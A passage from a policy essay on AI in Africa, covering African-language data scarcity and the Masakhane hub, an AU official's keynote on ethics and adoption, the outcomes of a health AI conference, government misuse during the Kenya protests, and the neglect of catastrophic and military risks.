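*Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*, a Research ICT Africa article about the Masakhane African Languages Hub, reports that Africa has over 2,000 languages but less than 1% of widely used training data reflects African linguistic contexts. The article does not list the datasets behind this figure, and scarce data does not by itself prove that a chatbot's answers are bad. The ITU speech uses an imagined case to illustrate how scarce data could lead to bad answers. A pregnant woman who asks a chatbot in English about swollen legs gets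 a warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication, while another who asks in Kiswahili may be told there is nothing to worry about. Kiswahili has tens of millions of speakers, so smaller languages would probably fare worse.

The hub is trying to improve both the data and the tests. It assesses models under everyday conditions, including different dialects and sentences that mix two languages, because a model can do well on tidy test questions and still fail real users. It aims to support more than 50 languages by 2030, a small share of the 2,000 but possibly a much larger share of speakers.

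Communities need control over their data as well as more of it. The hub wants contributors to be paid fairly, to know how others will use their recordings and to have a say in the results. This is data sovereignty for a community, and a government could deny it as easily as a foreign company could. Tombe and Kilungu note that Google funds the hub, which would give the company some influence over the hub's priorities even if it never tried to direct the work.

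AU leaders broadly share the concern. In her speech to the AI for Africa Summit, which the African Union published, Haddadi said the work would be incomplete until AI could "operate fluently in our local languages".

### How she weighs innovation against risk

The ethical risks Bekele-Thomas raised in the keynote were bias, threats to privacy and the exclusion of people whom AI does not serve well. She presented safeguards as helping adoption, calling ethical use critical to AI's "acceptance and success in Africa". She also treated slow adoption as a danger in itself, warning that Africa could fall behind in the "global AI race".

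This is reasonable in health, where many patients would otherwise see no specialist. A tool that is less accurate than a good specialist could still save lives. It could also do harm, for instance if a false all-clear discouraged a woman with cancer from seeking help. Whether to use it depends on how it performs on local patients compared with the care they receive now. The keynote did not propose such a test, though guidelines for AI in health could require one.

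Those guidelines, along with oversight and a means of redress, were supposed to be major results of the AI in healthcare conference. Daily News Egypt's *Egypt to Host Africa’s First AI Healthcare Conference at Africa Health ExCon* announced the event for 24–27 June 2025 in Cairo, as part of a larger health exhibition. The programme, *AI for Healthcare in Africa*, listed Bekele-Thomas as a speaker on the first two days. On the third, her agency was to present a draft roadmap, and governments and companies were to sign a declaration.

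The results seem to have been more modest. The exhibition took place, and AUDA-NEPAD co-hosted a roundtable there on health data and AI, according to allAfrica's *Africa Sets Course to Strengthen and Harmonise Health Data Governance*. Africa CDC promised to lead work on a continental framework for health data and bring it to the AU summit in February 2026, but after the summit it still described the framework as "forthcoming". There appears to be no public record that anyone adopted the declaration or the AI guidelines. A framework for health data would be useful, but it would not specify how accurate a hospital's diagnostic tools must be or how an injured patient could get compensation.

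Bekele-Thomas also said little about governments as a source of harm. She imagined them using AI to become "more responsive and transparent". Tombe and Kilungu describe how, during protests in Kenya against a tax bill two months earlier, activists built a chatbot to explain the 300-page bill and used AI to translate information about it into many of the country's languages. Meanwhile, networks of accounts spread pro-government hashtags with AI-generated images, and the government shut down the internet. Guidelines for hospitals would not address this, and governments may be reluctant to write rules that would.

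The keynote does not discuss catastrophic misuse of AI, such as help with biological weapons, or the possibility of people losing control of very capable systems. One defence of this omission is that present harms are more certain and African governments can do more about them. A health ministry can refuse to buy a biased tool, but it has little influence over an AI laboratory in California. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru goes further in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She considers warnings about human extinction overblown and says AI companies promote their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves.

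Gebru may well be right about the companies' motives, but that does not settle whether the danger is real. AI has become much more capable since Bekele-Thomas spoke in 2024, so the omission matters more now. African countries would have little say in how a foreign company handled a dangerous system, and they could suffer badly if it failed. Africa's low health spending, which Bekele-Thomas pointed out, would leave it poorly prepared for an AI-assisted pandemic. These risks give African countries a strong reason to seek a say in global rules, arguably a better one than those she gave.

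Putting access and present harms first still seems sensible for an agency with her mandate and budget. Some of the investments this requires would also help with larger risks, since a regulator that can test a medical tool has at least some of the staff and legal powers needed to deal with more dangerous systems. But it would be a mistake for the AU as a whole to leave the larger risks to others, and it has not entirely done so. The Continental AI Strategy provides for research on long-term risks, and ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026) reports that the AU's Peace and Security Council held a ministerial meeting on AI in April 2026.

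Military AI is already a danger in parts of Africa. Tombe and Kilungu point to Sudan, where both sides have used drones against each other and against civilians. Most systems now in use on the continent are only partly autonomous, but Tombe and Kilungu expect more advanced weapons to spread, including to armed groups. They recommend that the AU take part in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, a subject African policymakers have largely debated in private.
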